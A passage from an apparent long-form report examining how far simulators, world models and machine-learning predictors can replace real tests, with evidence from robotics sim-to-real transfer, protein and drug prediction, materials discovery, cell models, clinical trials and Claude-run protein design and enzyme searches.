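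Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, tested five versions of this approach on data about mirrors for machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heat makes the mirrors less reflective, and tests at high temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples. Li and Xiong fitted each version to measurements at up to 400 degrees and used it to predict reflectance between 400 and 500 degrees.

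The typical error was between 0.011 for the best method and 0.113 for the worst, on a scale where the simulator's highest possible reflectance was 0.68. Each method also gave ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of the new measurements, but the worst method's ranges contained none. The original Kennedy-O'Hagan approach had an error of 0.030, and its ranges contained 97.5 per cent.

The best method was Li and Xiong's own, which is designed to better separate a wrong θ from other errors. Its success is evidence that a simulator with the right physical constants can be useful beyond the tested range. But this is only one case, and the company that supplied the data had them altered for confidentiality. Both the best and the worst method gave estimates of θ with narrow uncertainty ranges, so Li and Xiong needed the high-temperature measurements to tell which one to trust.

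### Whether anyone can verify a simulator

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that no amount of testing can prove that a model of a natural system is true. Only a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, contains everything that affects the result. Natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect the result.

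The paper's main examples are models of water and chemicals moving through rock. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Geologists measure this in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's grid. Many combinations of guessed values can fit the observed water levels equally well, and two mistakes can cancel out without anyone noticing.

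When new measurements arrive, modellers usually have to adjust the model again to fit them. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They think it is weak support for predictions about the distant future, because an input error too small to matter over the period of the measurements may matter a great deal over a much longer one. This was a practical concern because officials wanted to use such models to judge whether nuclear waste would stay safely buried.

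Rykiel (1996) found the same dispute in ecology, where some writers considered validation essential and others impossible. Much of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Nobody can prove a model true, but people can check whether its predictions fall within a tolerance, as the National Academies recommend. Oreskes et al. accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that no scientific hypothesis can be certain.

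The same logic applies to real tests. Ten successful flights don't prove that the eleventh will succeed, because the weather may be different or a supplier may have changed a part. So the impossibility of verification doesn't show that engineers need real tests rather than simulations. Repeated adjustment is a better reason for caution, since a model that needed adjusting every time new data arrived will probably need it again. This is less of a problem for models of machines than for models of groundwater, because engineers can choose uniform materials, measure the parts and seal the machine off from its surroundings.

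### Getting by with an imperfect simulator

As with the footbridge, a safety margin can make up for a simulator's errors. Suppose the errors in a simulator's predictions of beam strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If an engineer makes the predicted strength 50 per cent greater than the load, about one beam design in 2,300 will be too weak. A simulator five times as accurate would allow the same safety with a margin of 7 per cent. The less accurate one is still adequate if the extra weight is acceptable. In a rocket it often isn't, because every extra kilogram of structure means less cargo.

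Engineers can also choose a design that works under every explanation the evidence hasn't ruled out. If the remaining explanations predict that the support will stretch by either 201 or 210 millimetres under full load, engineers can leave 250 millimetres of clearance without finding out which explanation is right. An experiment to settle the question would be useful to a scientist but wouldn't change the design.

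A simulator can also use the results of past tests. Engineers look up the strength of a grade of steel in tables based on samples pulled apart in past tests, rather than calculating it from the steel's atoms. They then use those figures to calculate the strength of bridges not yet built. People who share Yudkowsky's view expect a superintelligence to do much more of this, because it could combine many weak clues from existing records.

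How far this can go depends on what the records contain. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are

odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B).

If two hypotheses give the existing data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds, however intelligent the reasoner is. For example, records of bridges and steel samples may contain almost nothing that distinguishes two theories about a new kind of molecular machine. A more intelligent reasoner might notice a difference that people have missed, or find a design that works under both theories. If no such design exists, someone has to do an experiment.

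### Failures nobody has thought of

Lee's worry about unforeseen failures applies to all these methods. A thicker tank wall protects against higher pressure than expected, but not against sloshing. A design can work under every hypothesis on the engineers' list and still fail for a reason that isn't on it. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming count the absence of "features or science that we did not know to include" as part of model discrepancy, but engineers can't learn from that definition how large the resulting error is.

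Engineers can estimate the size of a simulator's error from experience when a new machine resembles earlier ones. If the last 20 simulators of aircraft wings were wrong by up to 15 per cent from all causes, including those nobody foresaw, a designer can allow for that much error in the next similar wing. There is no such record for the first machine of its kind, and the simulation lemma's worst case, a machine with a small unmodelled chance of breaking at each step, is a real possibility.

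Real tests also miss unforeseen failures that are rare. Five test flights have only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a hidden fault that ruins one flight in 1,000. But they have a 97 per cent chance of revealing one that ruins half of all flights, while a simulator that leaves the fault out will never reveal it, even in a million flights. For a new kind of machine, the first few real tests are therefore the hardest for a simulator to replace.

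## Robots trained or tested in simulation and then in the world

Robotics is a good field for measuring how much a simulator's errors matter because researchers can run the same controller (the program that decides how a robot moves) in a simulator and on a real robot. The drop in performance on the real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. It usually comes from errors in simulating friction and contact between objects, and from differences between real and simulated camera images.

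### Making reality one more variation

Domain randomisation deals with these errors by training a controller in many different simulated worlds. An engineer chooses a range for each quantity the simulator may have wrong, such as surface friction, object weight and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Before every practice attempt, the program picks a random value from each range. It also changes the lighting, colours and camera positions, and adds errors to the sensor readings.

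The controller learns by trial and error, keeping whatever earns rewards. A grip that works at only one level of friction fails in most attempts, so training replaces it with grips that work across the range. If the true values lie within the simulated ranges, the real world is one more variation. The engineer therefore only needs to know a range that contains the true friction.

*ZEST* (2026), which describes robots performing athletic movements, warns that varying the simulator's settings too widely can make a controller overly cautious or aggressive. Varying the settings also doesn't help with an effect that the simulator leaves out.

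### The Rubik's cube hand

The robot hand that Lee mentioned is the best-known early success. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network had to move the fingers without dropping the cube. The network practised entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

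The team had a program choose the ranges. Training began in a single simulated world, with settings based on measurements of the real hand. The program then set one quantity to the edge of its range and tested how well the controller performed. It widened the range if the controller did well and narrowed it if the controller did badly. By the end, the simulated cube could weigh from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity varied from about 60 to 140 per cent of its strength on Earth. The team also added disturbances from randomly generated neural networks to stand in for physical effects that nobody had modelled.

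In ten trials on the real hand, the best controller completed a sequence of 15 quarter turns 60 per cent of the time and a sequence of 26 turns 20 per cent of the time. No scramble needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and only about three arrangements need that many. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the success rates fell to 20 per cent for 15 turns and zero for 26. Because there were only ten trials, a measured rate of 20 per cent is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

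Randomising the training images was essential for judging the cube's orientation from cameras. A network trained without randomisation was wrong by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With it, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

Akkaya and colleagues compared simulated and real scores on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The table gives the average number of successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

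| How the team chose the ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, small ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, medium ranges | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, large ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, larger ranges and longer training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, the largest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The controller trained on hand-picked ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than the one trained for the same time on large automatic ranges, but did only a fifth as well on the real hand. One likely reason is that the simulated test used the hand-picked ranges, which favoured the controller trained on them.

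Changes to the equipment seem to have affected the results too. A controller from an earlier OpenAI project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. It averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

The controller had a memory, which it apparently used to learn about each cube while handling it. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which averaged 4 seconds. When the team suddenly changed the simulated physics, the flips slowed down and then gradually sped up again. A controller that can adjust to friction while handling an object depends less on the simulator having the right friction value.

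### Fifty seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous racing drone. The researchers measured the simulator's errors and corrected them, rather than randomising the drone's simulated physics.

Swift first trained in simulation for 50 minutes on a single workstation. It then made three real flights, lasting about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. The team compared the recordings with the simulation and found two errors. Swift's estimate of its position drifted, partly because its camera images blurred at high speed, and its acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction. The team added both errors to the simulator and trained the controller further. This follows the idea behind Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, using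 real tests to correct the simulator.

Swift then raced three human champions around a track with seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions.

The controller's success seems to have depended on the flight data. In simulated comparisons, controllers trained without the data, including one that used domain randomisation, could not finish a lap once the team added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. A second round of corrections brought almost no further improvement.

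The simulator drew on more than the fifty seconds of real flying, because its aerodynamic model also used measurements from flights on the track. The correction was specific to that drone and track, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed. Its opponents also needed real practice and had a week on the track before the races.

### Walking without real practice

Walking is now the clearest example of a skill robots can learn entirely in simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training two humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes of computing time. The simulator varied their mass, friction, motor settings and reaction delay, and in the harder version it also pushed them every one to three seconds.

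A gap between simulation and reality remains, but it is often small enough not to matter. *BFM-Zero* (2025) compares how closely a humanoid followed six movements, including dancing and marching, in a randomised simulation and in the real world. The real robot's average error was 42 per cent greater, a difference of less than one degree per joint.

Engineers can't always tell in advance what they need to vary in simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained robots to copy human movement, and some learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers then added random bumps to the simulated ground. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) tested walking in a facility resembling the Moon's surface. A controller trained without randomisation performed well in one test, while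 another trained with varied friction fell in some trials.

Robots that navigate by camera also have to cope with changes in appearance. In *VLK* (2026), varying the lighting and camera position raised a humanoid's walking success rate from 41 to 90 per cent. Varying only the lighting raised it to 87 per cent. These rates all come from a simulator, so they are only indirect evidence about real robots.

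### Pegs, parts and cloth

Handling objects is harder to transfer. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), humanoids had to walk to an object and then handle it. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations, the real robot succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time, against 46.7 per cent after training on 100 real ones. The robot failed more than half the time even with real demonstrations, so the simulator was probably not the main problem. When the team changed the robot's starting position, the tabletop or the objects, a controller trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The comparison is uneven, but it shows one advantage of being able to produce extra examples easily in simulation.

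Fitting parts together is difficult because a small error can jam them. *SPARR* (2026) notes that controllers trained in simulation often do worse on real assembly tasks, and adds corrections learned on the real robot. But in *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot entirely in simulation, using a hexagonal peg. It then succeeded in 95 per cent of trials across eight real insertion tasks it had not trained on. In other tests, their controllers inserted pegs with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres.

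Force sensors in the fingertips probably explain much of this success. If the peg hits the rim of the hole, the robot can detect the force and adjust, so neither the simulator nor the robot's estimate of the hole's position has to be exact. The task was also easier than assembling a product from loose parts, because the robot started with the part in its grip and a person had already guided the arm to the hole to record its position.

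Soft objects are difficult even to simulate. Many simulators attach cloth to a robot's gripper when it closes, so a grasp that would slip in reality can succeed in simulation. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which only friction and other contact forces hold the cloth. This simulator completed all 45 trials of a simple task (grasp, hold and release), while the existing simulators in the comparison failed every time.

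Hu and colleagues then moved a controller from this simulator to a real robot without further training. The order of difficulty across six tasks, including lifting silk and carrying a bag, was almost the same as in simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For six tasks without ties, this means two neighbouring tasks swapped places. Folding a T-shirt was hard even in simulation, where none of the six controllers tested succeeded more than 36 per cent of the time.

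The robot in that test had no real practice at the tasks, but its controller was based on π0.5, a general-purpose network already trained on large collections of robot data. In *Instant-Fold* (2026), another controller trained in simulation folded eight real garments it had not been trained on. The reported comparison covers only a single fold, and some failures occurred when the robot's arms blocked the overhead camera during a second fold.

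### Learning a simulator from video

A conventional simulator needs a digital model of every object, and matching its images to a real scene can take months. A world model avoids much of this work by learning from recordings. It is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often as video.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind built by further training Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on a large set of robot data. Given an image of a scene and a sequence of positions for the robot's arms, the simulator generates the video frames that should follow, from four camera angles at once.

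To test a controller, the team gives it the first image and lets it choose the next second of movement. The world model generates what the cameras would see during that movement, the controller responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so errors build up over a long run, as in the simulation lemma. A cup that shifts slightly in one frame may be out of the gripper's reach a few seconds later. If each of 25 segments had a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, about 22 per cent of runs would contain at least one.

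Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied 324,000 such segments, which they joined into runs of about 20 to 30. People compared each complete run with what had happened on a real robot. A blurry video with the right outcome scored 2 out of 3, while a convincing one with the wrong outcome scored 1. The best world models for testing controllers kept following the robot's actions over long runs, but did not necessarily produce the most realistic images. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that extra training with multi-step predictions improved agreement with real robots, but that tasks remained easier in the generated videos than in reality.

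### Ranking controllers before testing them

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight Gemini Robotics controllers in their world model and on a real two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction drawn from five tasks. The predicted and real success rates had a strong linear relationship. The world model ranked the controllers in roughly the right order but underestimated how often they succeeded.

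They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best controller, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is weak evidence by itself because it covers only a handful of conditions.

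The world model also revealed some dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to shut it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. But the generated videos contained errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere, and each test lasted only eight seconds.

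Later world models have achieved higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a ranking based on real-robot tests, for eight controllers. Testing all eight took 100 hours of processing on a high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In that experiment, however, the world model received the controller's sequence of actions in advance. Those actions probably came from the real sessions, in which case someone had to run the robot before making the prediction.

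Success rates in simulation can correlate highly with real ones and still differ from them. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of four tasks. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, argues that such predictions can still help developers rank controllers.

The ranking can also be wrong among the best controllers, where developers need it most. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator as the reference. In that simulator, the three best of eight controllers succeeded 79, 82 and 85 per cent of the time. One world model underestimated these rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, to about 67, 69 and 67 per cent. It ranked the best controller narrowly last of the three, although its estimates for all eight had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference rates.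 The other world model, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly.

Results also vary widely between world models. In another comparison with a conventional simulator, *BWM* (2026) reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six of them. Neither comparison included a real robot, so neither could reveal any errors in the reference simulators.

### How many real trials simulation saved

These correlations can't be used in the 1 − ρ² calculation for the number of real tests saved. Suppose one controller succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, both in a simulator and in reality. The simulator ranks them correctly, but it may not predict which of the first controller's trials will fail. To save real trials when measuring a single controller's success rate, the simulator has to predict differences between individual trials.

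Badithela and colleagues tested this with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each one from a single photograph and added about 2,100 other simulated objects. They then measured how well a controller that had learned to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. In this test, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over a quarter.

They also tested a controller based on π0, a general-purpose network, which had to put objects in a box from four starting positions. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and simulation cut the number of real trials needed by just over 20 per cent. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of trials. The simulated scores reflected the greater difficulty of that position but did not predict the smaller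 differences that remained.

To make the comparison work, Badithela and colleagues used the same random settings for paired real and simulated trials and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions. Even so, the outcome of a particular trial was very difficult to predict, partly because a real robot may succeed once and then fail from the same starting position.

### Tasks nobody has tried on hardware

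If the first premise means that only a perfect simulator can replace real practice, these experiments contradict it. OpenAI made only a rough attempt to match the physics of its simulated cube to a real one, yet the hand learned to turn the cube without practising on real hardware. It had 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would have been impossible with a real hand. Simulation has been much less successful at replacing the tests that measure how well a finished controller works. Badithela and colleagues still needed about three-quarters of their real-world tests.

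The researchers who used real robots all tested their controllers on them, so their results don't show that they could safely have skipped those tests. Close agreement between simulated and real results might justify fewer real tests of the next, similar controller. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on which controllers researchers test. A world model that works well for familiar controllers may make wrong predictions about one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Searching for the controller with the highest simulated score makes it more likely that researchers will pick one that exploits a flaw.

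Published results may also make transfer look easier than it is, because researchers can choose tasks they expect to succeed at, and successes are easier to publish than failures. These researchers also had existing robots, so they could measure the joints of OpenAI's hand, record Swift's flights and see the humanoids stumble. Someone designing a new kind of machine has no such measurements until they build part of it.

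Controllers can sometimes transfer to new tasks, as the peg-inserting robot's did, but that robot used the same arm and force sensors for every task. The designer of a machine that nobody has built may have only the simulated score. Two of OpenAI's block-turning controllers had similar scores in simulation, 42.5 and 46.7, but scored 2.7 and 32.0 on the real hand.

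## Predicting molecules, materials and cells before measuring them

Chemists and biologists often have to predict how something will behave before anyone has made or measured it, much like the designer of a machine that nobody has built. Some of them run blind tests, in which they fix the prediction before comparing it with a laboratory measurement, so nobody can adjust it to fit.

### Protein shapes

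A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Every two years since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have used amino acid sequences to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the next best method's typical error was about three times as large.

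AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from known structures and sequences, without simulating how the protein folds. A simulation that follows the atoms advances only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, and many proteins take milliseconds to fold, so it would need about a trillion steps. Google DeepMind instead trained a neural network on the Protein Data Bank, which then held about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. The network also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so DNA records contain clues about shape.

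AlphaFold shows that a program can replace many measurements without being a perfect simulator, but only after people had made many similar ones. Repeating those earlier measurements would cost about $17 billion, at the commonly quoted $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold is less reliable for flexible regions and for proteins with few known relatives. It gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which helps biologists decide where they still need an experiment.

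### How tightly a drug will bind

Most drugs work by sticking to a protein, but chemists can't tell how tightly a drug will stick from the protein's shape alone. CASP added a blind test of binding strength in 2024. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* reports that the drug company Roche supplied measurements for 140 pairs of a protein and a drug-like molecule, and 28 groups submitted predictions. The assessors later found that 18 of the measurements had already appeared in patents or papers and excluded them, but *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that the results were much the same with them included.

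Even the best predictions agreed only modestly with the measurements. In a second round, the groups were shown how each molecule sat in the protein, but this did not improve their predictions. The measurements covered only two proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* cautions that even the contest's full set of 229 structures with drug-like molecules covered only a handful of proteins.

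Boltz-2, a neural network released in 2025, does better. *STORM* (2026) lists Boltz-2's published correlations with measured binding strength on four datasets, ranging from about 0.34 to 0.66. The measurements already existed, so these were not blind tests. If a chemist has 100 candidate molecules whose binding strengths follow a bell curve, and the correlation is 0.65, the molecule with the best prediction will on average bind 1.6 standard deviations more strongly than a randomly chosen one. With a perfect predictor, the difference would be 2.5 standard deviations. Boltz-2's predictions are clearly useful for choosing a molecule, but the chemist still has to measure it to find out how strongly it binds.

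It's unclear how much physics Boltz-2 has learned. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) compares it with docking programs, which try to fit a molecule into a pocket in the protein and score the fit. Given one molecule that binds and one that doesn't, Boltz-2 scored the binder higher about 75 per cent of the time, against 58 to 65 per cent for docking. On another set, covering ten varied proteins, it barely beat docking. Its scores hardly changed when researchers moved the molecule to a different position or altered the amino acids around it, although real binding depends on both. However, the review cites Chen's finding that Boltz-2 did not repeat an error in its training data, which Chen takes as a sign that it has learned some physics. *STORM* doesn't use the protein's three-dimensional structure, yet its correlations were comparable to Boltz-2's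 on three of the four sets.

Adding more physics doesn't always improve predictions either. *Binding Free Energies without Alchemy* (2026) used 54 pairs of a protein and a small molecule to test two methods that simulate the atoms' motion. The simpler method's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with experiment. The other method added an estimate of how binding restricts the molecules' movement, a real effect, but its correlation was 0.65, apparently because the estimate was too noisy.

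### Proteins designed to order

A designer who can choose the molecule has an easier task than someone who must predict how a natural one will behave. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a test in which two versions of Claude had to design small proteins that would bind to 15 target proteins. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran specialist programs that generate proteins and predict their shapes, and picked 30 designs per target in each run. After giving the initial instructions, people helped only by approving requests such as network access.

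Two outside companies then made the proteins and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic says the typical success rate today is 10 to 15 per cent, but it calculated that range from a public database with a different mix of targets. Results for a single target make a better comparison. Against the protein RBX1, 40 per cent of one version's designs worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of the entries in an earlier contest.

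The success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. If each design had an independent 27 per cent chance of working, all 90 would practically never fail. The failures evidently had a common cause, so ordering more designs of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The designer's ability didn't reliably predict the results either. The version of Claude that Anthropic considers less capable succeeded against TNFα, a target of several major drugs, while the more capable one failed, and the company doesn't know why.

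These designs worked without a series of failed prototypes, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a capable designer can skip much of the trial and error. But the specialist programs were trained on the same kind of measured structures that AlphaFold was, and the laboratory tests still took weeks. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug.

### Crystals on paper and in the furnace

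In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used a neural network called GNoME to search for new crystals. A crystal is stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. The researchers used GNoME to estimate the energies of candidates, checked the promising ones with density functional theory, and trained GNoME further on the results. The search found 381,000 new crystals that calculations predict to be stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

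A low calculated energy doesn't show that a crystal is new or useful, or that anyone can make it. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were variants of known materials.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described using a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to try to make predicted compounds. Robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays, and software chose what to try next. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Only 37 per cent of the 355 recipes they tried produced their target, so the laboratory's success depended on testing many recipes quickly.

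Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The software had often analyzed the X-ray data incorrectly, and about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly occupy the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had assumed that each element would have its own positions.

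Disordered crystals become more stable relative to ordered ones as temperature rises. If two elements share positions equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, or about 0.06 electronvolts at 1,000 kelvin. That can easily outweigh the small energy difference that makes the ordered crystal look stable in a calculation at absolute zero. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

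The same problem came up with Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with requested properties. Researchers requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and MatterGen proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals. The prediction was useful, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out in 2025 that the compound's disordered form had been published in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

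### Why AI companies are building laboratories

Several AI companies now want laboratories of their own. Periodic Labs, whose founders include one of GNoME's leaders, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories. Its founders argue that AI systems need new experimental data, including results from failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. Anthropic has quietly set up a biology laboratory near San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. These companies evidently don't expect simulation to replace experiments soon.

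They do expect to run experiments faster. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, and much of the time a laboratory test takes is not spent on the physical process. In a second test by Anthropic, Claude analysed the raw data from a routine check of a chemical's identity and purity. Instruments collect such data in minutes, but the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude took 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 per cent, against the laboratory's 96.33. Even if progress can go no faster than real tests, those tests can still become much faster.

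### Cells

A living cell contains thousands of kinds of molecule that affect one another, and biologists don't know all the connections. Some have trained neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping to predict the effect of switching a gene on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Nature Methods).

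In one test, the networks had to predict how the activity of other genes would change when researchers boosted two genes at once. The networks had been trained on the effects of boosting each gene alone. For comparison, the researchers added the two separate effects. If one gene raised the activity of a third gene by three units and the other raised it by two, the sum predicted a rise of five. This method can't predict any interaction between the two genes, yet none of the networks beat it. For genes missing from the training data, the networks did not consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of all the changes seen in training.

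Miller, Mejia and colleagues replied later that year in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that most genes barely respond to most changes, so a model can score well on common error measures by predicting the average. The networks did better than such baselines on measures that give more weight to the genes that do respond. This criticism of the scoring is fair, but beating an uninformative baseline still falls far short of replacing an experiment.

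The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. Its scientists reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Contestants trained their models on half of the genes and predicted the effects of 100 that the organisers kept back. Some raised the official score in ways that had little to do with biology, exploiting flaws in the scoring rule much as a search for the highest score can exploit flaws in a simulator. Arc then added a prize for models that did well on a wider range of measures.

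Other researchers simulate a cell from its known chemistry. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois chose a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to 493 genes, about a tenth as many as *E. coli*. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg and colleagues simulated its whole life cycle of about 105 minutes, including growth, DNA copying and division. Each simulated cell took two graphics processors several days, dozens of times longer than the real life cycle.

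The program tracks molecules moving and reacting on a grid instead of following every atom. It matched the measured time between cell divisions and several other measurements, although the team had used laboratory data to set many reaction rates and guide the cell's growth. Chance events made every simulated cell different, as happens with real cells, so the simulation can at best match real cells statistically. Biologists still don't know what dozens of the bacterium's genes do, so the program can't include their effects.

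### People

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, even though they have usually worked in cells and animals. According to *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a report from the biotechnology trade association BIO, 52 per cent of drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 29 per cent passed the second phase, which tests for signs that a drug helps patients. In the third phase, which uses large trials, 58 per cent passed, and regulators approved 91 per cent of the drugs submitted to them. Multiplying these rates gives 7.9 per cent, or about one approval for every 13 drugs that enter trials.

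The second phase of clinical trials is the hardest partly because a drug can act on a protein exactly as its designers intended and still not help against the disease. Better predictions of binding strength don't solve that problem. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase, and four of ten drugs had passed the second. With so few drugs, the true second-phase success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so it may be no better than usual.

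Individual results since then have been mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, but each group had only about 18 patients. The same year, Recursion dropped a drug that its AI had picked out for a brain disorder, because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

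Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, beat a placebo in two large trials that its maker, Takeda, reported in December 2025. It is the best evidence so far that computer-aided design can lead to drugs that work in patients. The simulations helped chemists choose the molecule, but it still had to be tested in patients. Faster computers can't shorten these trials much, because researchers have to wait a year to learn whether a patient is better after a year, unless some earlier measurement reliably predicts the result.

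### An enzyme system in old DNA records

Yudkowsky's argument depends less on simulation than on how much a very capable mind could learn from data people already have. Anthropic announced a relevant discovery in September 2026. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched records covering 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies took part in the search, which lasted 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

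One copy of Claude noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". As The Indian Express notes, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty covers only the repeats and a partner protein.

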